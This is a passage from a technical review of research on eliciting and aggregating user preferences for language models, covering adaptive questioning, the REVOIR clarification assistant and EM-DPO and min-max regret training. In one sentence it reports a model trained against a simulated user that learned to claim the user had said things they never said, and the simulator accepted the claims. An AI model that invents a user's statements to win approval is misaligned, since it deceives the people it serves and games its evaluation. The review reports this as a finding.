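The system can pick its next question in several ways. One is to choose the question with the highest information gain, which for the regression means the largest expected reduction in the variance of its predictions for the other criteria. This avoids the problem with students and pensioners, because distinguishing between people with identical tastes doesn't improve any prediction. Another is to ask about the criterion that is hardest to predict. The researchers used validation data to choose the method for each dataset.

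The system was tested on medical, mathematical, commonsense and social questions, with 100 problems per dataset and 50 simulated users per problem. Each user cared about only two to four criteria and gave minimal replies. After the system had asked five questions, GPT-4.1 wrote an answer based on the predicted profile and then judged how well it suited the user. The table shows the average score over the four datasets, on a scale where 0 is a generic answer and 100 is an answer written with full knowledge of the user's preferences.

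| Method | Questions asked | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CollabLLM, a model trained for general interactivity | 5 | 22.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with instructions to ask about preferences | 5 | 25.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B trained to ask by reinforcement learning | 5 | 68.5 |
| Average preferences of the population | 0 | 75.5 |
| Bayesian adaptive questioning | 5 | 80.8 |

The paper emphasises the 12-point lead over reinforcement learning. The comparison with the population average is more useful to a developer, because that method doesn't ask users any questions. Asking five questions raised the score by only 5.3 points over that average. The reinforcement-learning system scored below the population average on three of the four datasets, and on the mathematical problems it asked everyone the same questions.

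How the system chose its questions mattered even less. On the judge's five-point scale, random questions scored within 0.01 of the best selection method on every dataset. In a separate analysis, five adaptive questions closed 24% of the gap between assuming average preferences and fully knowing the user's, while five random questions closed 21%, so choosing well saved about one question. The paper claims its method needs 2.5 to more than 15 times fewer questions, but that comparison is with reinforcement learning.

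Bose and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from the learned correlations, since almost any reply improves the other predictions. The formula for information gain may also partly explain the result. In the regression, the variance of a prediction consists of uncertainty about the learned weights plus a noise term that stays the same however many questions the user has answered. The formula therefore doesn't measure how much her answers have reduced the uncertainty about her.

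The results could be better or worse with real people, because their replies are less consistent than a simulator's. Simulated users can also hide a model's faults. When the researchers trained a model against a more talkative simulator, it learned to open its questions with "You mentioned", followed by things the user had never said, and the simulator replied as if it had said them.

### What to assume about everything else

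After five questions, the user still hasn't been asked about most criteria. The prompt for the final answer tells GPT-4.1 to use only preferences that the user stated and to "use neutral defaults" for anything they didn't discuss. But the profile that the Bayesian system passes on also contains its predictions for criteria it never asked about, and the prompt introduces the whole profile as information from a conversation with the user. GPT-4.1 can't distinguish these predictions from the user's answers, so the defaults apply only to criteria missing from the profile.

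The high scores probably depend on inferring preferences the user hasn't revealed. The prompted Llama model could list only preferences for which the user had given evidence, so its answers relied on neutral defaults for the rest, and it scored 25.3. It also asked worse questions, so the defaults can't account for the whole difference. Still, an answer based on population averages scored 75.5 without any information about the individual, on a scale where the generic answer scores zero. A neutral default suits few people when most of them lean the same way on a criterion.

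Filling the gaps with predictions from the population has the same drawback that Park and colleagues found in committing to the majority. It serves typical users well, but the average score doesn't show how users with unusual wishes fared. A developer could keep the predictions but label them as guesses in the prompt, so the model can make the guessed parts of its answer easy to change.

### Questions about habits and questions about today

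An assistant can assign the same probability that a user belongs to a group on the basis of different evidence. *Vision* (An, Xuan and colleagues, 2026), a paper about home assistants that act without being asked, argues that the evidence should determine which question the assistant asks. If it is relying mainly on what other people do, it should ask about a general preference, such as whether the user usually wants the blinds closed when the afternoon sun reaches her desk. If it already knows her habits but the current situation is unclear, it should ask whether she is working on the screen right now.

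The difference is measurable in bits. Suppose 70% of a travel company's customers always travel cheaply and 30% always travel in luxury. A new customer then has a 70% chance of wanting the budget plan. So does a regular customer who chose the budget plan for seven of her last ten trips and the luxury plan for the three that were celebrations. Asking the new customer whether she usually travels on a budget gains the full 0.88 bits of information about her choice, while asking whether she is celebrating gains none. For the regular customer, the question about celebrating gains the 0.88 bits and the question about her usual travel gains none.

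VPL could easily ask the regular customer the wrong question. It summarises her past choices in one vector, where seven budget trips and three luxury ones may look like a weak preference for budget travel. Unless her requests mentioned the occasion, its reward model could not learn that her choices depend on it. Bose and colleagues' system would start from scratch with each task, so it could ask about the occasion only if that were one of its criteria.

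A customer might also choose the luxury plan three times in ten on a whim. Then neither question would help, and the probability would stay near 70% no matter how many trips the assistant had seen. An and colleagues suggest that when more evidence no longer reduces the uncertainty, the assistant should stop looking for a single preference. It could rotate among acceptable options, pick the one that is easiest to reverse, or ask only when the consequences are significant.

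They report no experiments. It can also be hard to tell whether a user chose something on a whim or because of her circumstances. If the regular customer's luxury trips were random, the chance that they would fall on exactly her three celebrations would be 1 in 120, so the match is fairly good evidence of a pattern. But an assistant that checked 100 unrelated circumstances, each true of three trips, would have a better than even chance of finding at least one such match by accident. Asking her about the occasion would be a safer test.

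## Deciding whether a question is worth its cost: the REVOIR assistant

Even a good question about the occasion takes the customer's time. The assistant could instead send the budget plan and let her object if she is celebrating. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, an assistant that compares asking with acting at every turn.

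REVOIR models the conversation as an assistance game, a framework introduced in 2016 by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. The user and the assistant receive the same payoff, but only the user knows what she wants (her intent). She opens with a request, and they then take turns. The payoff is how well the final result suits her intent, minus the burden of the messages along the way. Because the payoff is shared, a question benefits the assistant only if it benefits the user.

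An ideal player would consider every way the conversation could continue, but that is far too much to compute in open-ended language, so REVOIR looks only one exchange ahead.

### How REVOIR decides

One ambiguous request in the experiments is "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" The film exists in several versions. At each turn, REVOIR does the following:

1. A language model lists five possible intents and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. Dividing each score by the total gives the weights.
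2. The model drafts an answer and scores how well it would serve each intent.
3. The model drafts five questions. For each question and each intent, it writes the reply such a user might give, updates the weights, drafts a new answer and scores that.
4. REVOIR asks the best question if the expected result, after subtracting the burden, is better than answering now.

Let $\theta_n$ be an intent, $w_n$ its weight and $\hat G(a,\theta_n)$ the model's score, from 0 to 1, for answer $a$ under that intent. $C$ is the burden of a message. If the answer ends the conversation, the value of acting is

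$$V^{\text{act}} = \sum_n w_n\,\hat G(a,\theta_n) - C(a)$$

and the value of asking question $q$ is

$$V^{\text{ask}}(q) = \sum_n w_n\big[V^{\text{act}}_{q,n} - C(r_{q,n})\big] - C(q)$$

Here $r_{q,n}$ is the simulated reply of a user with intent $\theta_n$, and $V^{\text{act}}_{q,n}$ is the value of acting after that reply. REVOIR asks only if $V^{\text{ask}}$ is greater than $V^{\text{act}}$ for the best question.

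Suppose the weights are 0.6 for the 1947 film, 0.3 for the 1994 remake and 0.1 for a television version (invented figures). Naming only the 1947 actor has an expected score of 0.6. If asking "Which version?" always led to a perfect answer, with a score of 1, REVOIR would ask whenever the burden of the question was below 0.4. But a short list of all three actors might score 0.9 with every user, and REVOIR would then ask only if the burden was below 0.1. An assistant can therefore answer without asking and still cover several versions. In this experiment, though, REVOIR drafted only one answer per turn, so it never compared a list with a single name.

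Users can set the communication penalty. In the question-answering experiment, messages carried no penalty up to a word budget, and the penalty then rose to 1 at twice that length. The smallest budget was 100 words per assistant message and 50 per user message. A one-sentence question and reply would normally fit within that, so the budget probably penalised long answers more than questions. In the household experiment, each question carried a penalty of 0.0005 on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiments therefore show little about how REVOIR behaves when questions are a real nuisance to the user.

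### Breakfast for someone with unknown preferences

The household experiment uses a benchmark from *ADAPT* (2025). In a simulated kitchen, an assistant prepares breakfast for one of 16 invented users, who have hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the share of those preferences that the finished meal satisfies. In each of four splits, 12 users' profiles were available for training or as examples, and the other four users were new.

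The main competitor is Reflection-DPO, a model trained to imitate a teacher that has access to the user's preferences. The teacher never needs to ask about them, so the training adds a step in which the model identifies a question that would have revealed the missing preference. Without this step, satisfaction fell from 44.1% to 17.5% because the model learned to ask very few questions.

| Method | Questions | Known users | New users |
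|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 27.5% | 28.6% |
| Reflection-DPO | about 10 | 44.1% | 42.9% |
| Always ask | about 22 | 52.1% | 50.8% |
| REVOIR, whole profiles | about 2 | 35.0% | 33.0% |
| REVOIR, separate preferences | about 2 | 51.5% | 49.5% |
| REVOIR, whole profiles, with examples | about 2 | 49.5% | 50.2% |
| REVOIR, separate preferences, with examples | about 2 | 58.8% | 56.0% |
| Told the preferences | 0 | 65.5% | 65.5% |

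With example profiles in its prompt, the best version of REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences. It beat Reflection-DPO by 13 to 15 points while asking about a fifth as many questions, and it beat the strategy of always asking by five to seven points. For known users, the examples included the user's own complete profile, so the 56.0% result for new users is a better guide to how REVOIR would perform with someone unfamiliar. That result had a standard deviation of 3.5 points across splits. Without examples, REVOIR only matched the strategy of always asking, but it used two questions instead of 22.

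The way REVOIR represented preferences made a larger difference. One version weighted six complete profiles, much as an assistant might weigh six preference groups. Another kept a separate probability for each of 16 statements, such as "avoids dairy". Both versions used the same rule for deciding when to ask, and both asked roughly two questions. Without examples of real profiles, the version with separate statements scored more than 16 points higher. Adding examples narrowed the gap to between six and nine points. Bose and colleagues similarly found that predicting each preference separately worked better than sorting users into fixed types.

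It is less clear why REVOIR stopped after two questions. A third was worth asking if it raised expected satisfaction by more than 0.05 percentage points, and a model that knew the user's preferences did seven to ten points better than REVOIR. Perhaps no single further question seemed likely to change the plan, or REVOIR's estimates were too noisy to detect a gain.

### Ambiguous questions

The other experiment uses CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions with answers for each possible meaning. One language model played the user and another scored the final answer from 0 to 1, so the results are average scores, not success rates. The table shows the scores for Llama-3.1-8B, first when the answer ended the conversation and then when the user could correct it. ReAct is a standard method in which the model reasons briefly before each action and decides for itself whether to ask. REIGN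 is a version of REVOIR that values a question by its information gain.

| Method | Questions | Score | Questions + corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 | – | – |
| REVOIR, smallest budget | 1.94 | 0.537 | 1.00 + 1.25 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, largest budget | 5.57 | 0.553 | 2.58 + 1.27 | 0.562 |
| REIGN, smallest budget | 1.96 | 0.526 | 2.24 + 1.39 | 0.560 |
| Ask until uncertainty is low | 3.86 | 0.522 | 9.91 + 1.95 | 0.541 |
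| ReAct | 3.80 | 0.541 | 4.45 + 0.64 | 0.568 |
| Told the correct answer | 0 | 0.619 | – | – |

Even a model that was told the answer and rephrased it scored only 0.619. With about two questions, REVOIR closed a third of the gap between the score for answering immediately and 0.619. ReAct scored about the same but asked twice as many questions. However, REVOIR used four times as many tokens as ReAct to decide. Differences of 0.01 mean little here, because REVOIR's score varied by nearly that much between neighbouring budgets.

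On GPT-5.4-mini, REIGN and the uncertainty rule came close to REVOIR's scores but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. ReAct did worse because it seldom asked. The researchers also varied how much GPT-5.4-mini reasoned before each ReAct step. Above the "low" setting, it asked very few questions, and its scores improved little and irregularly. The researchers found similar trends in other reasoning models. They suggest that the models use the extra reasoning to word a better answer, not to check whether they have understood the request. This fits the earlier finding that asking models to reason step by step barely improved their handling of uncertain preferences.

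When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered at once with some reasoning, it outscored every method that asked questions. For example, its answer about Santa listed four versions of the film with their actors. The scoring favoured such lists because it did not penalise length. But when a question has a few short answers, many users would probably prefer a list to being asked what they meant.

### When the user can correct the answer

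A question burdens everyone, whereas only the users whose answer was wrong have to write a correction. With the Lisbon payoffs and a 70% chance of "budget", asking gives an expected 9.7 points before the burden. If a question or a correction each subtracts half a point, asking first yields 9.2. Sending the budget plan and waiting for objections yields 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8.5 = 9.55. In general, if the assistant guesses right with probability $p$, acting first is better when

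$$(1-p)\,C_{\text{correction}} < C_{\text{question}}$$

At 70%, asking is worthwhile only if a correction is more than 3.3 times as burdensome as a question. This assumes that a correction reveals as much as a reply to the question and, as before, that the user notices the wrong answer and it does no lasting harm. Asking first is better again if fewer than about 82% of luxury travellers would object to the budget plan.

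REVOIR adds the prospect of a correction to the value of acting:

$$V^{\text{act}} \approx \sum_n w_n\,\hat G(a,\theta_n) - C(a) + \big(1-\max_n w_n\big)\sum_n w_n\big[R_n - C(m_n)\big]$$

Here $m_n$ is the correction that a user with intent $\theta_n$ would write, and $R_n$ is the expected score of the next answer, minus its own burden. REVOIR treats the chance of a correction as one minus the largest weight. When corrections were possible, REVOIR asked about half as many questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues say that its total of questions and corrections also fell, which is true for every budget except the smallest, where the total rose from 1.94 to 2.24. The other methods' totals mostly rose much more.

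Part of the drop in questions may come from the formula, which can give credit for both a first answer and its correction for the same user. Suppose five intents have equal weight, the first answer would be half right for all of them, and a corrected answer would score 0.7. Ignoring burdens, the formula gives 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 1.06, more than a perfect answer could earn. The researchers argue that an answer the user corrects would have scored close to zero for that user. But their scoring prompt gives half marks to partial answers, so the formula overvalues acting when the assistant is unsure.

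Real users may also correct an assistant less often than simulated ones do. Nine people read logged conversations along with the user's intended meaning, and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but they would have accepted ten of the 18 answers it rejected. The researchers judged that six of those ten conflicted with the intended meaning. An assistant that relies on users to correct it would have left those six mistakes in place.

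### Asking when uncertainty passes a threshold

Earlier methods mostly ask the user a question when some measure of uncertainty is high enough. *CLAM* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2022) gave a GPT-3 model examples of ambiguous and clear questions, then used the probability the model assigned to "ambiguous" to decide whether to ask for clarification. Without this step, the model rarely asked about ambiguous questions, even though it could recognise them.

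Zhang and Choi (2025) point out in *Clarify When Necessary* that ambiguity alone is a poor reason to ask a question. "She's from Boston" could refer to Boston, Georgia, but it rarely does. A model may also be unsure because it doesn't know a fact, and no reply from the user will help with that. Their method writes a clarifying question, samples ten possible replies, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures the entropy of the groups. The assistant then asks about the requests with the highest entropy, up to a fixed share of the total. Across six combinations of task and model, the method scored between 0.50 and 0.63 at identifying which answers clarification would improve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

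Such rules also ignore the stakes, so each task needs its own threshold. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared tuned thresholds and fixed numbers of questions with a one-step rule much like REVOIR's. In a guessing game, correctly identifying an animal was worth 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis was worth 10.

| Cost per question | Best tuned alternative | Value-of-information rule |
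|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.96 |

The rule won without any tuning when the cost per question was low, but lost when it was high. At the highest cost, the best alternative was to ask nothing. With correct probabilities, the rule should do at least as well as asking nothing, on average, because it calls for a question only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. So unless the rule's negative score is due to chance, the model overestimated how much its questions would help.

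### Weights that are not probabilities

Dong and colleagues tested their model's confidence calibration, which was reasonable for animals and worse for diagnoses. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues report no such test in the main text or the appendices, although REVOIR's weights are less like probabilities. If two intents score 10 and 8, the question-answering version divides each score by the total, giving weights of 56% and 44%. The household version with whole profiles applies a softmax, which in its plain form would give 88% and 12%.

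With the Lisbon payoffs and a one-point penalty per question, the assistant would ask at a weight of 56% and commit at 88%. Committing when the correct weight is 56% loses the user about 2.1 points, while asking when it is 88% loses her about 0.2, so weights that are too extreme are the more serious fault.

The scores also leave out how common each intent is. In theory, REVOIR starts from a prior and updates it by Bayes' rule, but in the question-answering experiment, the model scores each intent only on whether the user's replies are consistent with it. A remark that fits budget and luxury travellers equally well would give them equal weights, even if 70% of travellers are on a budget. The prior affects the weights only indirectly, through which intents the model finds plausible enough to list.

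One appendix tests a different error by having the simulated user brush off a fifth of the questions with replies REVOIR had not been told to expect, such as "Just go with your best guess". REVOIR still had the highest score when its answer was final, and in further tests it performed well even when the user brushed off most questions. It therefore tolerates unhelpful replies, but misleading ones would be a harder test. In the household experiment, the same Llama model played the user and forecast the user's replies, with nearly identical prompts, so the forecasts were probably more accurate than they would be for a real person.

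REVOIR looks only one exchange ahead, which would remain a problem even with correct weights. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure of "budget", and each reply to a question is right 80% of the time. One reply of "luxury" lowers the probability of "budget" to 69%, which still favours the budget plan, so REVOIR assigns no value to asking. Two such replies would lower it to 36% and change the plan. If the replies are independent, being able to ask both questions is worth about 0.15 points, but REVOIR never asks the first. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest estimating the value of several questions together.

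A developer could test the weights and the forecasts together by having the assistant draft an answer before each question and another after the reply, then comparing their scores. If REVOIR predicts that its questions will raise the score by 0.10 on average but they raise it by 0.04, it is asking too many questions. The test should also include random questions at points where REVOIR would have answered without asking, to catch cases in which the assistant was wrongly confident.

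## Training one compromise model for users whose group is unknown

REVOIR works out a response for each user as the conversation goes on. A developer can instead train a single model for all groups in advance, called a compromise policy. This makes sense when the assistant won't learn anything about the user's group, or when the developer can afford to run only one model. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) first look for groups among the annotators and train a model for each, then use the results to train the compromise policy.

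Developers usually teach a model what people like from annotators' choices between two answers to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a reward model to these choices, so that the difference between two answers' scores gives the probability of each choice, as in VPL. They then train the language model to earn high scores without moving too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model. It uses the language model's own change during training as the score:

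$$r(y) = \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model now writes answer $y$, $\pi_0(y)$ is that probability before training, and λ sets the penalty for moving away from $\pi_0$. If training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one, their scores differ by 1.39λ. With λ at 0.1, the value in the experiments below, the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 53%. DPO adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Like RLHF, it assumes that all annotators share one set of scores.

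### Finding the groups

EM-DPO, the first stage, drops that assumption. It keeps one model for each group and repeats two steps:

1. It estimates how likely each annotator is to belong to each group, given the choices that annotator made.
2. It retrains every group's model on all the data, counting each annotator's choices in proportion to the probability that the annotator belongs to that group.

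The first step again uses Bayes' rule, here to calculate the probability that an annotator belongs to each group. The prior is the current estimate of each group's share, and the evidence is the annotator's choices. Each group's model is used to calculate how probable those choices would be for a member of that group.

Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and an annotator has made three choices. Group A's model gives those choices probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8, and group B's model gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3. The products are 0.336 and 0.06, so the probability that she belongs to A is 0.336 / (0.336 + 0.06), or about 85%. Her choices then get a weight of 0.85 in training A's model and 0.15 in training B's. Each group's new share is the average, over all annotators, of the probability of belonging to that group.

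If all the models started out the same, every annotator would fit each of them equally well and the models would never separate. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore start from clusters found by a simpler algorithm, and they acknowledge that the result can depend on the starting point. The developer also has to choose the number of groups. Chidambaram and colleagues chose four for both of their datasets, although one had only three kinds of user. They chose four because the gap between the models' scores for preferred and rejected answers stopped growing much beyond that number, while accuracy showed no trend.

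The paper doesn't test whether the group probabilities are calibrated, and its formula for how probable a choice is under a group's model includes λ in the derivation but not in the summary of the algorithm. If, without λ, each of an annotator's 32 choices favours group A by 2.7 to 1, together they make A practically certain. If λ is 0.1, the same models give odds of only 1.1 to 1 for each choice and about 25 to 1 for all 32, or 96%. An assistant that reused these probabilities to decide when to commit would need to check them first.

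### Shifting weight to the worst-served group

The second stage looks for the single model with the smallest maximum regret. The regret of group $k$ is the average score it loses when it gets answers from the shared model π instead of its own model $\pi_k$:

$$R_k(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_k}[r_k(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_k(y)]$$

Each group's scores $r_k$ come from its own model, so this stage doesn't need a reward model either. Training begins with equal weights for all groups. After every few batches, the algorithm measures each group's regret and raises the weights of the groups with the most regret.

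In the Lisbon example, if budget travellers have 70% of the weight, the best single answer is the budget plan, which gives luxury travellers a regret of 7. The algorithm then moves weight to the luxury travellers. Once the budget travellers' weight falls below 4/7, the spread becomes the best answer. Both groups then have a regret of 3, so neither needs more weight.

Chidambaram and colleagues also describe a variant that takes less compute. It picks one of the group models at random for each request, using the probabilities that minimise the largest regret. In the Lisbon example, it would send the budget plan 9 times out of 16 and the luxury plan otherwise, which gives each group a regret of 3.9. This variant can't do as well as the spread, because neither group's model would write a spread.

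### Why pairs of answers can hide the groups

All this depends on finding the right groups, and two-way comparisons don't always contain enough information for that. Chidambaram and colleagues prove it for a simple model in which a user's taste is a list of numbers β, and the user's score for an answer is the sum of its features weighted by β. Let $d$ be the difference in features between two answers, and σ the function that turns a difference in scores into a probability of choosing the first answer. If half the users have taste β and the other half have the opposite taste, −β, the share who choose the first answer is

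$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(\beta\cdot d) + \tfrac12\,\sigma(-\beta\cdot d) = \tfrac12$$

because σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t). Every comparison splits 50–50, whatever the answers and however strong the tastes. A population of people who don't care at all would produce the same data. If each annotator makes only one comparison, even infinitely many annotators can't reveal which population it is.

Offering a third answer can distinguish users with opposite tastes from indifferent users. Suppose the answers are short, medium and long, with feature values of −1, 0 and 1, and that half the users have a taste of 2 for length and half have a taste of −2. When they choose among all three, 12% choose the medium answer and 44% choose each of the others. Indifferent users would choose each answer a third of the time.

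Choices between two answers and choices among three differ in how users' tastes average out. When tastes are weak, the share of users choosing the long answer over the medium one is about the average of 1/2 + β/4 − β³/48 over users. Apart from the constant, both this approximation and the exact series contain only odd powers of β, so equal and opposite tastes cancel. The share choosing the medium answer out of three is about the average of 1/3 − β²/9, where opposite tastes don't cancel because β² is positive for both.

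For the general case, the paper relies on a theorem that Fox and colleagues proved in 2012. With unlimited users and at least three options, a single choice from each user is enough to identify the whole distribution of tastes, under three further conditions:

- Extreme tastes are rare enough for the distribution's averages of β, β², β³ and so on to determine it. This holds for most common distributions.
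- The features of the answers vary continuously in every direction around zero.
- The options that users see don't depend on their tastes.

The last condition may not hold for a deployed assistant, because people with different tastes ask about different things. The theorem also assumes that scores are linear in known features, and the paper leaves other kinds of reward model as an open question.

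Asking each annotator for more comparisons also helps. Chidambaram and colleagues show that enough varied comparisons determine one person's taste, but the number needed grows with the number of features, which is large for a realistic model. Detecting that a population is divided takes far fewer comparisons. If every annotator in the example compares a long answer with a medium one for two different prompts, each annotator's two choices agree 79% of the time in the divided population and 50% in the indifferent one. A developer who has only two-way comparisons should therefore at least record which ones came from the same person.

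### Results with simulated users

The first dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, contains survey answers by country. The researchers simulated 1,500 annotators from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, who answered 32 questions each. They drew each answer at random from the survey answers of the annotator's country and treated a second randomly picked option as rejected. The second dataset contains 990 phrases about personality, such as "act wild and crazy". The researchers invented three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and each simulated user made a single choice. The base model was Mistral 7B.

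| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GlobalOpinionQA** | | | | | |
| Min-max regret training | 0 | 0 | 1.73 | 0 | 1.73 |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.78 | 0 | 3.18 | 0 | 3.18 |
| Group model picked at random | 2.84 | 2.61 | 3.54 | 0 | 3.54 |
| **Personality phrases** | | | | | |
| Min-max regret training | 0 | 3.44 | 0 | 1.74 | 3.44 |
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 4.14 | 0 | 1.46 | 4.14 |
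| Group model picked at random | 5.98 | 6.26 | 4.44 | 4.80 | 6.26 |

A zero means the group does at least as well with the shared model as with its own. This can happen because each group's own model also had to stay close to the starting model.

On the survey data, the method reduced the largest regret by 46% compared with ordinary DPO. On the personality data, the reduction was only 17%, and group 4 did slightly worse than before. The paper describes the regret on the personality data as almost halved, but that is true only in comparison with picking a model at random, which is easy to beat.

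It is unclear how much of the improvement came from shifting weight between groups. With equal group weights, every annotator counts the same and the procedure is ordinary DPO. The step size was 0.01, so under the update rule as printed, a group with a regret of 3.18 gets a weight only 3% higher than a group with no regret. If each update instead builds on the last, as is normal for this kind of algorithm, the ratio between the two weights could reach 1.9 after the 20 rounds. Those rounds also used 160,000 comparisons, more than three times as many as the survey dataset contains, so longer training may explain part of the gain.

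These regrets are for the groups that EM-DPO inferred, and were calculated using those groups' own models. If EM-DPO sorted users poorly, a low regret means little. That may have happened with the personality data, since the table has four groups for three personalities. The next table shows how often the best available model predicted each personality's choices.

| Training on the personality data | Personality 1 | Personality 2 (opposite of 1) | Personality 3 |
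|---|---|---|---|
| True groups known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Ordinary DPO | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |

Ordinary DPO did little better than chance for the two opposite personalities, as the proof predicts, and learned mainly from the third. Training on three-way choices improved accuracy for the two opposites but lowered it for the third personality. Most of the gap between ordinary DPO and the models that knew the true groups remained. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this experiment, because the phrases' trait scores are only −1, 0 or 1, not continuous.

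Finding groups hardly changed accuracy on the survey data. Accuracy averaged 73.0% across the four countries for ordinary DPO, 73.5% for EM-DPO and 74.0% for models given each annotator's country. EM-DPO had much larger gaps between the scores of preferred and rejected answers, larger even than those of the models given the countries. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that EM-DPO found structure within countries. But the simulated annotators from a country all drew their answers from the same distribution, so there was no structure within countries to find. A larger gap at the same accuracy means only that the model's preferences are the same but stronger.

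The accuracy figures also depend on someone picking the right model for each group, which an assistant can't do when it doesn't know the user's group. No people judged the answers, so the experiments can't show whether users would notice the lower regret.

### Worst-off group, largest regret or average

Minimising the largest regret is one possible target for a single model. In the Lisbon example, maximising the average payoff selected the budget plan, maximising the lowest payoff selected the consensus answer, and minimising the largest regret selected the spread.

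Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) chose the maximin target in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They assign each annotator to the most likely group, fit a reward model for each group, and at each training step improve the language model for the group with the lowest average reward. They also prove that a single reward model must leave a group worse off than a model of its own would. The minimum shortfall grows as the group's tastes become more distinctive and as its share of the annotators shrinks.

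In experiments where GPT-4 simulated the annotators, a single reward model correctly predicted the choices of two equally large groups 67% and 70% of the time. When one group was ten times as large as the other, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

In three comparisons, language models trained on data dominated by the majority beat the base model in 45% to 46% of cases by the minority's standards. Models trained with MaxMin-RLHF did so in 56% to 60% of cases, with no loss for the majority. However, the MaxMin models apparently learned from evenly mixed groups. Compared with ordinary training on an even mix, they gained only two to eight points by the minority's standards, and a win rate measured on 50 test prompts has a standard error of about seven points.

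MaxMin-RLHF also takes a lot of computation. *MPO* (2025), which proposes mixing models after training, criticises it for needing several reward models and for unstable training. Chidambaram and colleagues avoid the reward models, and they minimise the largest regret instead of maximising the lowest reward.

That replacement removes a more basic problem, which is that the maximin choice can depend on an arbitrary constant. In the Lisbon example, adding the same number of points to every luxury payoff changed the maximin choice, but not the choices based on regret or the average. Such a constant is arbitrary in a reward model fitted to people's choices, because those choices can be used to infer only differences between scores.

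In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) argue for ranking answers by their average score. Many different sets of scores can fit the same choices, so they ask which ways of combining the groups' scores give the same ranking for every set that fits. Under weak assumptions, only weighted sums do, which rules out maximin and multiplying the groups' scores. They choose the average because any other weights would treat people unequally, though they accept that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight. Their proof doesn't rule out using regret, because regret also depends on each group's score for its favourite answer.

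These methods infer how much people care from how consistently they choose, which can skew both the average and regret. If luxury travellers click more carefully than budget travellers without caring more, their scores will still be further apart, and they will have more influence on the result.

### Why anonymous comparisons don't reveal the average

Even a developer who wants the highest average reward can't tell from anonymous comparisons which model achieves it. In an example based on one in *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025), an assistant could add a joke to its answer. The joke is worth 1 point to 70% of users and −10 to the other 30%, so it lowers the average reward by 2.3 points. Users in the majority choose the version with the joke 73% of the time, and the others almost never do. The joke therefore wins 51.2% of comparisons, and ordinary training teaches the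 assistant to add it.

Now suppose everyone finds the joke very slightly pleasant, at 0.05 points. It again wins about 51.2% of comparisons. The data are the same, but the joke does considerable harm on average in the first population and a little good in the second. Shirali and colleagues prove that this problem arises whenever there are at least two answers and two types of user, for any smooth relation between scores and choices.

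Each comparison records only which option a user chose, not how strongly they preferred it. Someone who loses 3 points from the joke rejects it 95% of the time, and someone who loses 10 rejects it practically always, so the data barely distinguish them. Aouad and colleagues show that, with normally distributed features, standard training weights each user's taste by how unpredictable that user's choices are. For a single comparison, someone with a 1-point preference would have about four times the weight of someone with a 3-point preference.

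What standard training follows instead is the Borda count, under which the mid-priced Lisbon plan came first although it was nobody's favourite. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with enough data, DPO ranks answers in this order. They illustrate the difference with summaries of three lengths and three equally common types of user:

| Summary | Type A | Type B | Type C | Average reward | Comparisons won |
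|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 50.3% |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |

DPO favors the medium summary, which has the lowest average reward. Types A and C both prefer it to the short one, and the comparisons hardly reflect that B loses three times as much as either of them gains. Shirali and colleagues call this promoting mediocrity. Maximin would also select the medium summary, because it is the only one that gives every type some reward. A model that writes short and long summaries equally often has the smallest maximum regret, 2 points compared with 3 for the medium summary.

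As with the Lisbon plans, a Borda ranking depends on which answers the comparisons include. Shirali and colleagues tested this on 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, with rewards estimated for political groups. By changing how often each option appeared, which does not affect its average reward, they could change the ranking for 306 questions and the winner for 136. For half of those 306 questions, shifting less than a quarter of the appearances from some options to others was enough to change the ranking.

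*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how much average utility can be lost, in the worst case, by training one model for everyone. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1 and users pick an ideal answer over a useless one 99.3% of the time. If each user makes one comparison, there are populations in which the best possible average utility is about 2.5 times what any training method achieves. Nash learning, which looks for a model whose answers win at least half the time against any other model's, never does worse than this limit. RLHF and DPO can do much worse, especially when they must keep the model close to its starting point.

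### What additional data can recover

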